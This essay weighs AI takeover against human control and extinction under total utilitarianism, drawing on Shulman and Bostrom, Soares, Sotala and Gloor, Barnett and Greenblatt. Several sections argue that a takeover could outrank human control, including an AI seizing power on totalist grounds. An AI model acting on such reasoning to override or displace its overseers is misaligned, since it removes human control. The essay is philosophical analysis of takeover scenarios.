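Running a digital mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, which could instead run a second mind at normal speed. Both options produce about the same total amount of life per year, so a totalist gains little from speed. Speed matters more on views that give priority to individuals who already exist, since they can enjoy the extra years themselves.

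The fourteen-stars example should trouble a preference totalist. If every satisfied preference counts, an AI civilization could score very highly by running vast numbers of simple programs, perhaps without consciousness, whose only preference is already satisfied. Some preference theories exclude such desires as unreasonable, or count them only if the being endorses them. Shulman and Bostrom thought that digital minds could probably meet these requirements too.

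The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper confuses individuals with groups. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be an individual, but reproductive capacity only shows that digital minds could outnumber us, and a billion ordinary minds include no super-beneficiary. The distinction could matter for deciding who has the strongest claim to something, but under totalism, one mind with a thousand units of welfare is exactly as good as a thousand minds with one unit each.

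It is an open question whether many small minds or a few large ones would produce more welfare from the same resources. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind, the best use of a star is a vast number of tiny minds. If welfare grows faster, the best use is a few gigantic minds, and a single ruling AI might then hold much of the welfare in its galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

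### When a takeover ranks above human control

Bostrom's earlier estimates were that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10²³ biological people or 10³⁸ digital minds. Suppose that all the lives are equally good, and that humans settle every star but refuse to create digital minds. Their future scores

10²³ / 10³⁸ = 10⁻¹⁵.

An AI civilization that devoted a millionth of its resources to happy digital minds would score 10⁻⁶, a billion times as much. It could do this without caring about humans, or even after killing them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that on many views, failing to create super-beneficiaries would itself be an existential catastrophe.

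Humans can also create digital minds, of course. If they devoted 1% of the supercluster to happy ones, they would score 0.01 and the AI civilization would need to do better than that. Super-beneficiaries therefore raise the possible score of both futures. They allow a takeover to rank above human control, but only if the AI systems make better use of them than people would. (The later debate over deliberate and incidental value is about whether to expect this.)

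Once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism has a harsh implication. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that we ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful. They didn't recommend this, and argued that a compromise could satisfy nearly everyone. They compared three policies:

| Policy | Super-beneficiaries | Humans | Value to a totalist | Value to ordinary humans |
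|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | Very low by comparison | The best option |
| B | 100% | 0% | The best option | Disastrous |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% | About 99.99% of B | Perhaps over 90% of A |

A hundredth of a percent of ten trillion stars is a billion stars, or one for every ten people in a population of ten billion. Someone unsure whether totalism is true could reserve that share for people, giving up a tiny amount of expected welfare to avoid risking humanity on a moral theory. A totalist AI dividing up the stars would likewise lose almost nothing by leaving people a billion of them.

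Keeping the agreement is harder than designing it. Digital minds could reproduce until they vastly outnumbered humans, then vote to change the split. Even sooner, a universal basic income that paid everyone equally would fall below what a human needs to live. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, though they note that engineering someone's preferences to guarantee consent may be objectionable.

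They add that a mind's origin, like its material, doesn't affect its moral status. Limiting how many digital minds people create would still not necessarily be discrimination, since we would probably also limit how many babies people made if they could make one every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine.

### Soares's seven bins

Shulman and Bostrom mostly considered what is possible, but in 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, estimated what is likely. He and a colleague, Rob Bensinger, sorted possible futures into seven bins. The last column places the bins on the 0-to-1 scale, assuming that value means total welfare, although Soares meant something broader.

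| Bin | What it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong Utopia** | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 0.95 to 1 |
| **Weak Utopia** | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human-like civilizations | Below 0.95 |
| **Pretty Good** | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | Lower, but clearly positive |
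| **Conscious Meh** | Plenty of conscious experience, no worse than an empty universe | 0 or somewhat above |
| **Unconscious Meh** | Little or no conscious experience, such as a universe of tiny molecular squiggles | About 0 |
| **Weak Dystopia** | Worse than an empty universe | Below 0 |
| **Strong Dystopia** | About as bad as physically possible | Far below 0 |

Soares then considered four scenarios, giving rough odds that he described as unstable and off the cuff.

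**Humans with friendly superintelligence.** People work out how to aim a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. Soares thought this was our best chance of turning the universe's resources into flourishing, and that it would go drastically better than anything humans could do alone.

In Soares's scenario of humans without superintelligence, people somehow never develop advanced AI or radically enhance their own intelligence. He gave 4-to-1 odds that aliens or their AI would eventually overpower them, with a 50% chance of defeat by evolved aliens and a 30% chance of defeat by misaligned alien-built AI. That left a 20% chance that humans would keep control. If nobody interfered, the chance of at least a Weak Utopia was about 82%, so humans would get there under their own control about 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.82).

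In the **aliens with friendly superintelligence** scenario, a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem takes over our part of the universe. Soares found the result hard to predict, but thought it could plausibly be drastically worse than what unaided humans would produce. His wild guess was that a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI.

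In the misaligned AI scenario, humans build a superintelligence that doesn't want what they would ideally want. Soares expected this to go drastically worse than a takeover by random aliens. He expected that, by default, it would produce a valueless wasteland extending to the borders of distant alien civilizations, which is closest to Unconscious Meh.

So Soares ranked most misaligned takeovers as roughly equal to empty extinction. He thought machines could be people, and he hoped that we would build conscious minds with new kinds of desires and joys. But he didn't expect an AI to create such minds unless someone aimed it at a good future.

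This conflicts with Christiano's thought experiment as well as his 25% figure. Christiano thought a civilization evolved in a simulation could be a good successor. Soares advised against producing AI through a more evolution-like process, because even evolved aliens might have values that lead to much worse outcomes than human values would.

Much of the difference comes from how precise a civilization's goals have to be to produce a good future. One comment under Soares's essay compared a good future to a combination lock with a thousand digits, where getting even 1% of the value requires the first 999 to be right. If so, an AI civilization with nearly right values would usually create very little value. Totalism's target is simpler than the mixture of fun, beauty and friendship that Soares had in mind, but an AI still has to create minds that can feel.

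### Does intelligence bring consciousness with it?

Soares thought consciousness was a contingent product of evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains under particular constraints, and the resulting brains happened to be conscious. An AI might do everything a brain does to solve problems without having the features that make the brain conscious. On this view, aliens would be more likely than AI systems to be conscious, since they would have evolved too.

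Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey had similar doubts. They thought AI systems may lack structures that are crucial for consciousness because they acquire abilities in a different order from animals. A chess program, for example, didn't have to find food or avoid predators before it learned chess. Others suspected that only living tissue can support experience, or that no computation is enough for it.

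Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system does, not on what it is made of. One argument for this, which survey participants also mentioned, asks us to replace a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job:

1. Each part sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so the person keeps thinking, acting and talking in the same way.
2. At the end the brain is entirely artificial.
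3. If consciousness required biology, it would have to fade or vanish along the way while the person went on sincerely reporting that nothing had changed.
4. That seems implausible, so consciousness probably doesn't require biology.

A critic can reject the fourth step. Even if the argument works, it covers only systems organized like a brain. A superintelligence might be organized very differently, and functionalism would then leave open whether it is conscious. One can therefore accept every step and still agree with Soares about misaligned AI.

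One also needs a reason to expect AI systems to develop the relevant functions. Some survey participants thought that intelligence above a certain level brings consciousness by default. Others pointed out that training resembles evolution in some ways, since it can put AI systems into complex environments where rewards are rare and delayed. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, likewise expects unaligned AIs to be conscious. He thinks they will share human social and moral concepts because they will probably learn from human data, even if their preferences turn out different. But a system can learn from books what people mean by pain without feeling any, so shared concepts are weak evidence of consciousness.

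### What the experts expect

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 academics in philosophy, cognitive science and related fields, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds with at least roughly as much capacity for welfare as a typical human.

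| Question about digital minds | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Are they possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone or anything ever create one? | 73% |
| Will one exist by 2025? | 4.5% |
| By 2030? | 20% |
| By 2040? | 40% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2100? | 65% |

The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the academics, and 15% among the forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

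A larger and more representative survey gave similar results. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, asked AI researchers and members of the US public when AI systems might have subjective experience. The median answers in both groups implied a 50% chance by 2050. The paper also cites a poll at a consciousness conference in 2018 and 2019, in which about two-thirds of respondents believed that current or future machines could be conscious.

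According to the literature review in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, most academic experts agree that current AI systems are not yet conscious. By 2025 the AI company Anthropic had nonetheless published a welfare assessment of one of its models and started a research program on the subject. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants thought it would not be especially hard to build a system that meets the main indicators of consciousness in the literature. If so, a system that met them might convince fewer people than expected that it was conscious.

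None of these figures is the probability that an AI civilization would be conscious after a takeover. The 73% is lower than the 90% partly because some participants expected a catastrophe, such as human extinction or loss of control, to come first. A single digital mind in a laboratory would count as a yes, even if the AI systems that later took over were all unconscious.

The written answers bear more directly on whether an AI civilization would contain welfare. At least one participant suggested that AI systems that had disempowered humans might make themselves conscious out of curiosity. The answers also included the possibility that a superintelligence would have no reason to create digital minds, or that belief in consciousness and its importance is a passing phase.

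If the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median participant expected digital minds to have as much total capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its creation. Participants were split on whether people would create digital minds deliberately or as by-products. Most doubted that minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years. Shulman and Bostrom's claim was about what mature technology would allow, so this doubt doesn't refute it.

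### How the probability changes the ranking

Let *p* be the probability that an AI civilization's minds are conscious and *s* the score it would get if they were. If an unconscious civilization scores 0, a takeover's expected score is *p* × *s*. Suppose that *s* is 0.5 and that human control would score 0.3:

| Probability of consciousness | Expected score of a takeover | Compared with human control at 0.3 |
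|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Worse, and level with empty extinction |
| 1% | 0.005 | Worse |
| 20% | 0.1 | Worse |
| 60% | 0.3 | Equal |
| 90% | 0.45 | Better |

The scores are made up, but they show that a takeover can outrank extinction much more easily than it can outrank human control. It outranks extinction whenever *p* and *s* are both positive. Even if *p* is only 1%, the takeover's expected score is 50 billion times the value of letting ten billion people keep one star. A totalist who maximizes expected value should therefore care more about a small change in *p* than about whether the AI systems spare humanity, unless survivors could influence what happens to the other stars.

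If digital minds are impossible, humans couldn't create them either, so arguing that they are impossible in order to lower *p* has less effect on the comparison with human control than it appears to. Suppose that humans would devote 10% of the supercluster to happy digital minds and the AI systems 1%. If digital minds have a 90% chance of being possible, the expected number at any time is 9 × 10³⁶ under human control and 9 × 10³⁵ after a takeover. If the chance is only 1%, the expected numbers are 10³⁵ and 10³⁴. Human control is ten times better in both cases. Adding the 10²³ biological people who could live in the supercluster instead hardly changes either total.

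So the survey's 90% matters little to the ranking, and a dispute about whether silicon can ever feel may not change it. The ranking depends more on how likely it is that the digital minds an unaligned AI builds would be conscious, given that digital minds are possible. Soares and Barnett disagree about this. If the probability is only 10% in the example, the value of the takeover falls from a tenth of the value of human control to a hundredth.

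A higher probability of consciousness improves a takeover's rank only if the conscious minds have good lives on average. Caviola and Saad's participants leaned slightly toward expecting digital minds' welfare to be positive overall but reached no consensus. If *s* is −0.5 instead of 0.5, a 20% chance of consciousness puts the takeover at −0.1, and an AI civilization without consciousness would be better.

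## 2016 to 2021: how an AI takeover can rank below extinction

An AI civilization can be worse than no civilization if it contains more suffering than happiness. Even without any suffering, it can be worse if it takes stars that somebody else would have used better. Lukas Gloor and others at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin wrote about AI and suffering from 2016 on. Most work on who else might use the stars came a little later.

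### How much suffering a totalist would accept

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. For a totalist, an outcome can fit this definition and still be excellent. Suppose that the supercluster holds 10³⁸ digital minds and that 1% of them are as miserable as the others are happy. That makes 10³⁶ miserable minds, but total welfare is still 98% of what it would be if everyone were happy. Sotala and Gloor thought that classical utilitarians would try to avoid such an outcome but might accept it if it made even more happiness possible. Classical utilitarians would always reject a history in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones overall.

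A totalist, though, adds up welfare rather than counting how many lives are good. If sixty people have lives at +1 and forty have lives at −5, most people are happy but the total is −140, so a totalist would prefer an empty universe, which totals zero.

### Workers that feel pain

An AI with no wish to hurt anyone could still create suffering on the way to something else. Sotala and Gloor's argument goes roughly like this:

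1. Many kinds of animals have something like pain, which steers them away from harm.
2. Since evolution arrived at pain, it may be the simplest way of doing that job.
3. A superintelligence would want helpers, such as robots or programs without bodies. If pain made them work most efficiently, it might build helpers that feel pain.
4. Humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to a superintelligence without rivals, so it might have no motive to spare its workers.
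5. Vast numbers of workers could therefore suffer.

The workers might not have much happiness to make up for it. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that supplies everything its workers need and is trying to stay in control has little use for workers who build up resources of their own, so it might make them able to feel fear but not joy.

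The step from animals to AI workers is the weakest. Evolution can only modify existing animals, whereas a superintelligence could design workers from scratch. A robot could record damage as a number, or copy what another robot learned from an accident. The philosopher David Pearce has argued that minds could be motivated by "gradients of bliss", feeling less wonderful when something goes wrong but never feeling bad. But nobody knows whether such minds would be the best workers. Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive, at least under some conditions.

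The ranking also depends on how complex a system must be to suffer. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create huge numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, it may be rare. Happiness might then be rare for the same reason, in which case the AI civilization would score about 0.

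### Simulations

A superintelligence would have less freedom to remove pain from a simulation, since simulations are meant to be accurate. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI that studies human psychology by simulating people in enough detail to make them conscious, then destroys them. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligence evolves, and so whether to expect rivals in space. A faithful simulation of that history would include its hunger, disease and predation.

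But an AI might not need many such simulations. It could learn a lot from coarse models that contain no conscious minds, and it could stop once it had its answer.

Sotala and Gloor also worry about extortion, in which an AI creates suffering minds to pressure someone who cares about them. After a complete takeover, aliens may be the only ones left to extort.

This can affect the ranking even on a small scale. Suppose the AI devotes 1% of cosmic resources to minds that suffer as a by-product, and that each unit of resources produces a thousandth as much suffering in them as it would produce happiness in the best possible minds. The outcome then scores −0.00001. That loss is a hundred million times as large as the value of letting ten billion people keep one star, so sparing humanity would not bring the total back above empty extinction.

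Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a little benevolence could outweigh a lot of such suffering. Some civilizations might devote resources to minds designed to feel as much pleasure as possible, and others to minds designed to suffer as much as possible. The pleasure or suffering of these minds could be far greater than that of minds that exist to do a job. As long as civilizations create somewhat more of this extreme pleasure than of the extreme suffering, the total is positive. In the example above, spending 0.001% of the resources on the happiest possible minds would cancel the suffering.

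Sotala and Gloor note an exception, a single uncompassionate power that stops anyone from creating the happy minds. An AI takeover fits that description well. So Shulman's argument is more reassuring about a future with many powers, or one that humans control, than about one controlled by a single indifferent AI.

### Nearly right goals

By-products alone probably can't bring a future anywhere near −1. Somebody would have to optimize for suffering, or for something very close to it.

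Sotala and Gloor thought an AI with nearly human values could do this by mistake. An AI that learned human values from history might give too much weight to the human habit of celebrating cruelty, or to attitudes like those of some people in Victorian London, who opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause "lascivious" dreams. If an AI contains a complete description of what humans value, a change as small as a flipped sign could also make it minimize that value instead of maximizing it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested never putting a complete description into an AI, so that such a change could not make it pursue the worst outcomes.

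An almost aligned AI could therefore rank far below one that cares only about something irrelevant to welfare, or far above it if the alignment mistake is harmless.

Even an AI with exactly totalist values might create suffering. Sotala and Gloor imagine a utilitarian superintelligence that takes seriously Bostrom's estimate of how many lives are lost with each second of delay. It might send out colonizing robots that suffer, because designing painless ones would take too long. A totalist would have to approve of this if the figures were right.

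### If somebody else would use the stars

Empty extinction scores 0 only if nobody else ever uses the resources. Brauner and Grosse-Holz pointed out in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018) that other animals would probably survive most disasters that killed all humans. One of those species might develop technology during the hundreds of millions of years that remain, or aliens might arrive.

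The value of empty extinction is then

*q* × *v*,

where *q* is the share of the resources that others would use and *v* is the score of a future in which they used all of them. If others would use 30% of the resources at a value of 0.1, empty extinction is worth 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. An AI that takes all the resources prevents this, so its own future must be worth more than 0.03 to rank above extinction.

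| What the AI does | Score | Compared with empty extinction at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Builds unconscious machines and leaves people one star | 0.0000000000001 | Worse |
| Devotes 1% of the resources to the happiest possible minds | 0.01 | Worse |
| Devotes 5% to them | 0.05 | Better |
| Creates some suffering workers and no happy minds | −0.00001 | Worse |
| Aims at a utopia and gets it badly wrong | −0.2 | Far worse |

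The first row reverses the earlier result that a takeover sparing humanity is slightly better than extinction. Even if others used only a billionth of the resources, again at a value of 0.1, empty extinction would be worth a thousand times as much as one star full of happy people.

This assumes that the AI expands into space. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would leave space open to any later civilization. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that a misaligned AI would probably colonize space.

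### How near the aliens might be

The best-known estimate of how many alien civilizations there are starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) assumes that advanced life must complete several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* hard steps, a planet's chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*.

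With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so if their planets are suitable, nearly all advanced life should appear long after today.

Earth's history gives a rough value for *n*. On planets that complete all *n* hard steps, the steps and the time left over at the end have the same average length. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.4 / (*n* + 1) equal to 1.1 gives about 3.9 steps. Using the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear instead gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a cautious middle value.

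They explain our early arrival by proposing that civilizations like ours can arise only before "grabby" aliens fill the universe. These aliens expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent civilizations like ours from arising there. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must therefore be early.

The model also needs estimates of how often grabby civilizations appear and how fast they expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate the frequency by treating the present as a typical date for such a civilization to begin, and the speed from the fact that we don't see any. We would probably see slow expanders long before they arrived, but aliens traveling at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after their light did.

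On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between a hundred thousand and thirty million galaxies. The project's website, *Grabby Aliens*, gives rounder figures of one such civilization per million galaxies and a meeting in roughly a billion years.

If this is right, *q* might be close to 1. In the model, civilizations expand until they meet, so if Earth produced none, its neighbors would eventually settle the space it left empty. The loss would come mainly from the delay, while stars burned unused. *What Is At Stake?*, an essay on Hanson's blog, similarly concludes that humanity controls its descendants' experiences for roughly the next billion years, before they meet aliens, and its influence on the mix of cultures afterward.

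A successor species on Earth is harder to count on. If the step from ordinary animals to a technological civilization was easy, another species might well take it in the next billion years. If it was one of the hard steps, the Earth will probably become uninhabitable first.

There are good reasons to doubt that *q* is so high. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying many factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, and some of these factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg's summary of a paper with two colleagues, reports a large probability of little or no alien life once that uncertainty is included. The expected number of civilizations can be high even if we are almost certainly alone. For example, a 1% chance of a thousand civilizations within reach and a 99% chance of none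 gives an expected number of ten.

Still, a totalist who maximizes expected value needs to know only the average share that aliens would use. A 30% chance that aliens would use everything gives the same *q* as certainty that they would use 30%.

The estimates also depend on how we reason from the fact that we exist, and philosophers have not settled which approach is right. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares several. The self-indication assumption gives extra weight to theories on which more observers are in our position, so it tends to favor a universe where civilizations are common. The self-sampling assumption, which Hanson and colleagues use implicitly, treats us as a random sample from the observers who actually exist.

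*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that expanding machines may leave only faint traces. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding, and *q* could be higher. But if these machines are not conscious, they could take many of the stars without adding any welfare, and *v* would be low.

### Whether the others would do any good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected a nonhuman civilization to do worse than a human one. They judged futures by the values we would hold after careful reflection, and thought those values probably depend partly on human culture and brains. The argument is weaker for a total utilitarian, since aliens might value happiness too.

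Their formula separates a future's happiness from its suffering. Suppose that a human-run future would contain 0.4 of happiness and 0.1 of suffering, for a score of 0.3. Suppose also that the others' happiness and suffering would add up to half as much, 0.25 instead of 0.5, and that *q* is 30%. The value of empty extinction then depends on how much happiness the others create for each unit of suffering:

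| Others' happiness per unit of suffering | Value if others used everything | Value of empty extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the same as humans) | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.107 | −0.032 |

In the last row, empty extinction is worse than a universe without welfare because it leaves room for a civilization that does more harm than good. An AI that filled the universe with unconscious machines would keep that civilization out, and so would rank above extinction. Displacing others therefore lowers a takeover's rank only if they would have made the universe better.

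Aliens can also lose control to their own machines, and Soares guessed that a third of advanced species do. This is another reason not to assume that *v* is as high as it would be for a civilization of thriving aliens.

In a later forum discussion, Maxime Riche distinguished more sharply between aliens and misaligned AI. If we can't predict how humans would differ from a typical alien civilization, we should expect about the same value from both. But a misaligned AI isn't a random draw from those civilizations, and Riche considers releasing one strongly negative.

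### Human-run futures

Humans who settle the stars also keep other civilizations out. If human control scores 0.3, and extinction that leaves no AI behind scores 0.03 because others might settle the stars instead, then preventing that extinction gains 0.27 rather than 0.3. Preventing a takeover by an AI without welfare still gains 0.3, because the AI would also keep other civilizations out, so the takeover scores 0.

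The difference becomes large if the others are nearby and about as good as we are. If they would use 90% of the resources at a value of 0.3, empty extinction is worth 0.27. Preventing it then gains only 0.03, while preventing the takeover gains 0.3. A totalist who believed this would worry much less about a pandemic that killed everyone than about a misaligned AI.

Human-run futures can also contain enormous suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered a future that extends today's world into space, animals included. Insects and spiders outnumber people by at least a hundred million to one, and many die painfully soon after they hatch. Total welfare was positive when Brauner and Grosse-Holz weighted each animal by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. The square root gives an animal with a millionth of our neurons a thousandth of our weight instead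 of a millionth, so the unhappy small animals outweigh the happy people.

People who live in space could create new beings that suffer, even if they don't take insects along. Sotala and Gloor mention games with conscious characters who exist for players to kill. They also consider an AI that gives each living person a planet or galaxy with no rules about what happens there. They think some owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty.

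The main reason for optimism is that few people want suffering for its own sake. Ben West described people who tolerate factory farming as "not evil, just lazy". They want cheap meat and would probably accept a painless substitute if it were cheaper. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise expected future agents to be indifferent to our values far more often than opposed to them. If even a few of those agents deliberately create happiness, that happiness could outweigh a good deal of accidental suffering.

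Humans could also decide not to settle space if they concluded that it would do more harm than good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled the value of keeping this option open. They assumed that the future's value probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, and found that the option was worth 0.07. It adds so little because people wise and selfless enough to decide against settling space would probably have settled it fairly well anyway, while an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to hold back.

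## 2024 to 2025: whether human control would produce more welfare than AI control

Soares expected most misaligned AIs to leave a wasteland, and Christiano guessed that they would recover about a quarter of the value at stake, but neither of them was judging by total welfare alone. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, did judge by total welfare, and found no clear reason to prefer human control. The argument goes roughly like this:

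1. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization behind. AI systems that replaced humanity would probably build one, so a takeover costs only the difference between a human future and an AI future.
2. A totalist doesn't care which kind of mind has the welfare. Making an AI want what humans want therefore adds nothing to the total by itself.
3. Alignment helps only if it makes future minds more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create other happy minds.
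4. Aligned and unaligned AIs would come out of similar training on human data, so they are about equally likely to be conscious. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might enjoy making them.
5. Few humans are totalists, and AIs that learn from human writing will probably pick up human moral concepts. They could turn out to care about happy minds as much as people do, or more.
6. So for a totalist, the value of aligning AI is very uncertain and may be close to zero.

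The fifth step assumes that people don't generally aim to increase total welfare. Apart from having children, Barnett wrote, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. Many human preferences also conflict with totalism. People like wilderness and would object to covering it with data centers, even ones full of happy minds. Birth rates are falling in much of the world, yet no country has tried the drastic measures that a strict totalist might recommend to raise them. If aligned AI makes a small human population extremely rich, total welfare could be lower than if a much larger population of AIs each had less wealth.

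An earlier version, from February 2024, is in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a page of short posts begun in 2020. There Barnett described speeding up AI as a kind of "population accelerationism" and wondered why so few effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) had explored the idea. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that few of them are strict hedonistic utilitarians, which probably explains it. Barnett isn't a strict totalist either, and supports alignment work for the sake of people alive today.

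### Employees and usurpers

Barnett called an AI "unaligned" if it doesn't exactly share the preferences of its makers or users. Most employees are unaligned with their employers in this sense, which is why they need to be paid, but they usually still cooperate and share the surrounding culture. Barnett assumed that companies would keep training AIs to behave acceptably even if every alignment researcher quit, and thought unaligned AIs were more likely to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people than to overthrow governments.

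Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety and wrote some of the longest replies, asked what AIs would value given that they had successfully seized power, probably against human resistance. Such AIs are a narrower group than AIs in general, and not a typical one. The friendliness of ordinary AI systems is therefore weaker evidence about a takeover than about the gradual, legal transfer of influence that Barnett expects.

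This selection may not make the AIs worse by totalist standards. An AI might seize power because it wants to make paperclips, or because it is a totalist and thinks humans are wasting resources in space that could produce more welfare. But any estimate of an AI's values has to account for whatever makes it willing to take over, and Barnett's comparison with employees leaves this out.

### Deliberate and incidental value

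Greenblatt's main objection concerned the source of the welfare. Whether humans or AIs were in control, he expected the "vast, vast majority" of value to be deliberate, meaning welfare that somebody set out to create. The rest would be incidental value, which is welfare that arises as a by-product, for example because the minds that run factories happen to enjoy their work.

Christiano had made a similar argument in 2018, in the comments on the essay about good successors. Suppose an AI wants a certain kind of object to exist, and these objects turn out to be conscious and have good experiences. Christiano doubted that this would produce a morally significant amount of welfare, because no one would be optimizing for it. The AI would build the objects for its own purpose and would have no reason to make them happier or to produce more happiness per unit of energy.

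The difference could be large even if few people create welfare on purpose. Imagine a civilization that devotes 99% of its resources to ordinary economic activity, which yields one unit of welfare per unit of resources. The other 1% belongs to people who design minds to be as happy as possible and get 1,000 units of welfare from the same resources. Out of every 100 units of resources,

- ordinary activity yields 99 × 1 = 99 units of welfare, and
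- the people who aim at welfare get 1 × 1,000 = 1,000.

The total is 1,099, and the 1% supply about 91% of it. The other 99% of the civilization makes little difference to the total unless it creates suffering.

The ranking of human and AI control then depends on whether an AI civilization would have a similar minority. The table gives total welfare relative to a civilization with no such minority, for two assumptions about how much better deliberate creation works:

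| Share of resources devoted to creating welfare | 10 times as dense | 1,000 times as dense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 2 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 11 |
| 2% | 1.18 | 21 |

In the right-hand column, humans with a 1% minority produce eleven times as much welfare as AIs without one. If the AIs have a 2% minority, they produce nearly twice as much as the humans. In the middle column both differences are small, so Barnett's near-tie still holds. Nobody knows the true density, but Shulman and Bostrom's list of ways digital minds could surpass us is a reason to expect a high figure.

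A minority that aims at good experiences also has to aim at the right ones. Greenblatt thought that two civilizations could each maximize what they regard as good experience and still differ in value by a factor of 100 or more, judged by either one's standards. If an AI minority with 1% of the resources produces only 10 units of welfare per unit of resources instead of 1,000, its civilization scores 1.09, about a tenth of the human score.

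The minority can also determine whether the total is positive or negative. If ordinary work is mildly unpleasant, at −1 instead of +1, the human civilization in the example still totals about +9, while an AI civilization with the same workers and no minority totals −1, which ranks below an empty universe.

### Barnett's answer: selfish happiness counts too

Barnett replied that Greenblatt was wrong to treat consumption as a rounding error. People consume things largely in order to be happy. If an AI gave itself an extremely intense pleasure for selfish reasons, that would be worth as much as another AI's doing the same thing out of altruism. (Barnett at first accepted a summary on which most value would come from the minds of workers, then withdrew it.)

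This is a good point about motives, but it doesn't support the case for incidental value. An AI that redesigns itself to feel as much pleasure as possible is aiming at welfare, so the pleasure is deliberate value even though the motive is selfish. Under totalism, welfare counts the same whether the motive is selfish or altruistic.

Greenblatt answered that selfish people would create too few minds. There are about 10¹⁰ people. Even if each had a million times the welfare of an ordinary person, the total would equal only 10¹⁶ ordinary lives, far short of the 10³⁸ digital minds that the supercluster could support. Producing more happiness than one mind can hold requires creating other minds, which a purely selfish person has little reason to do. Selfish AIs could number far more than 10¹⁰ if they wanted to multiply. Greenblatt also guessed that current training methods would give AIs preferences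 about what happens in the world rather than about their own experiences, in which case they wouldn't pursue pleasure for themselves.

So Greenblatt doesn't need AIs to be less generous than people. It is enough if they mostly want things other than experiences.

Greenblatt gave several reasons to expect a substantial minority under human control. Some of the richest people already spend much of their wealth on what they call altruism. People with very long lives and much greater intelligence might think harder about ethics, and Greenblatt expected those who did to converge to some extent. Altruists could also trade for more computation. In one of Greenblatt's examples, 10% of the wealth belongs to people who want to use vast amounts of computation to do as much good as possible, while everyone else competes for status by buying land on Earth or the best-looking stars. The altruists could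 then buy computation cheaply. If the others sold half of theirs, the altruists would end up with 55% of all computation (10% plus half of 90%).

Most of this is a forecast. Some rich people do give money away, but rarely to create new happy minds, and nobody has observed what people conclude after thinking for a million years. Barnett, who doesn't believe in objective moral truths, saw no reason why different people should reach the same conclusions after reflection, and asked why Greenblatt would trust other humans, but not AIs, to do the reflecting.

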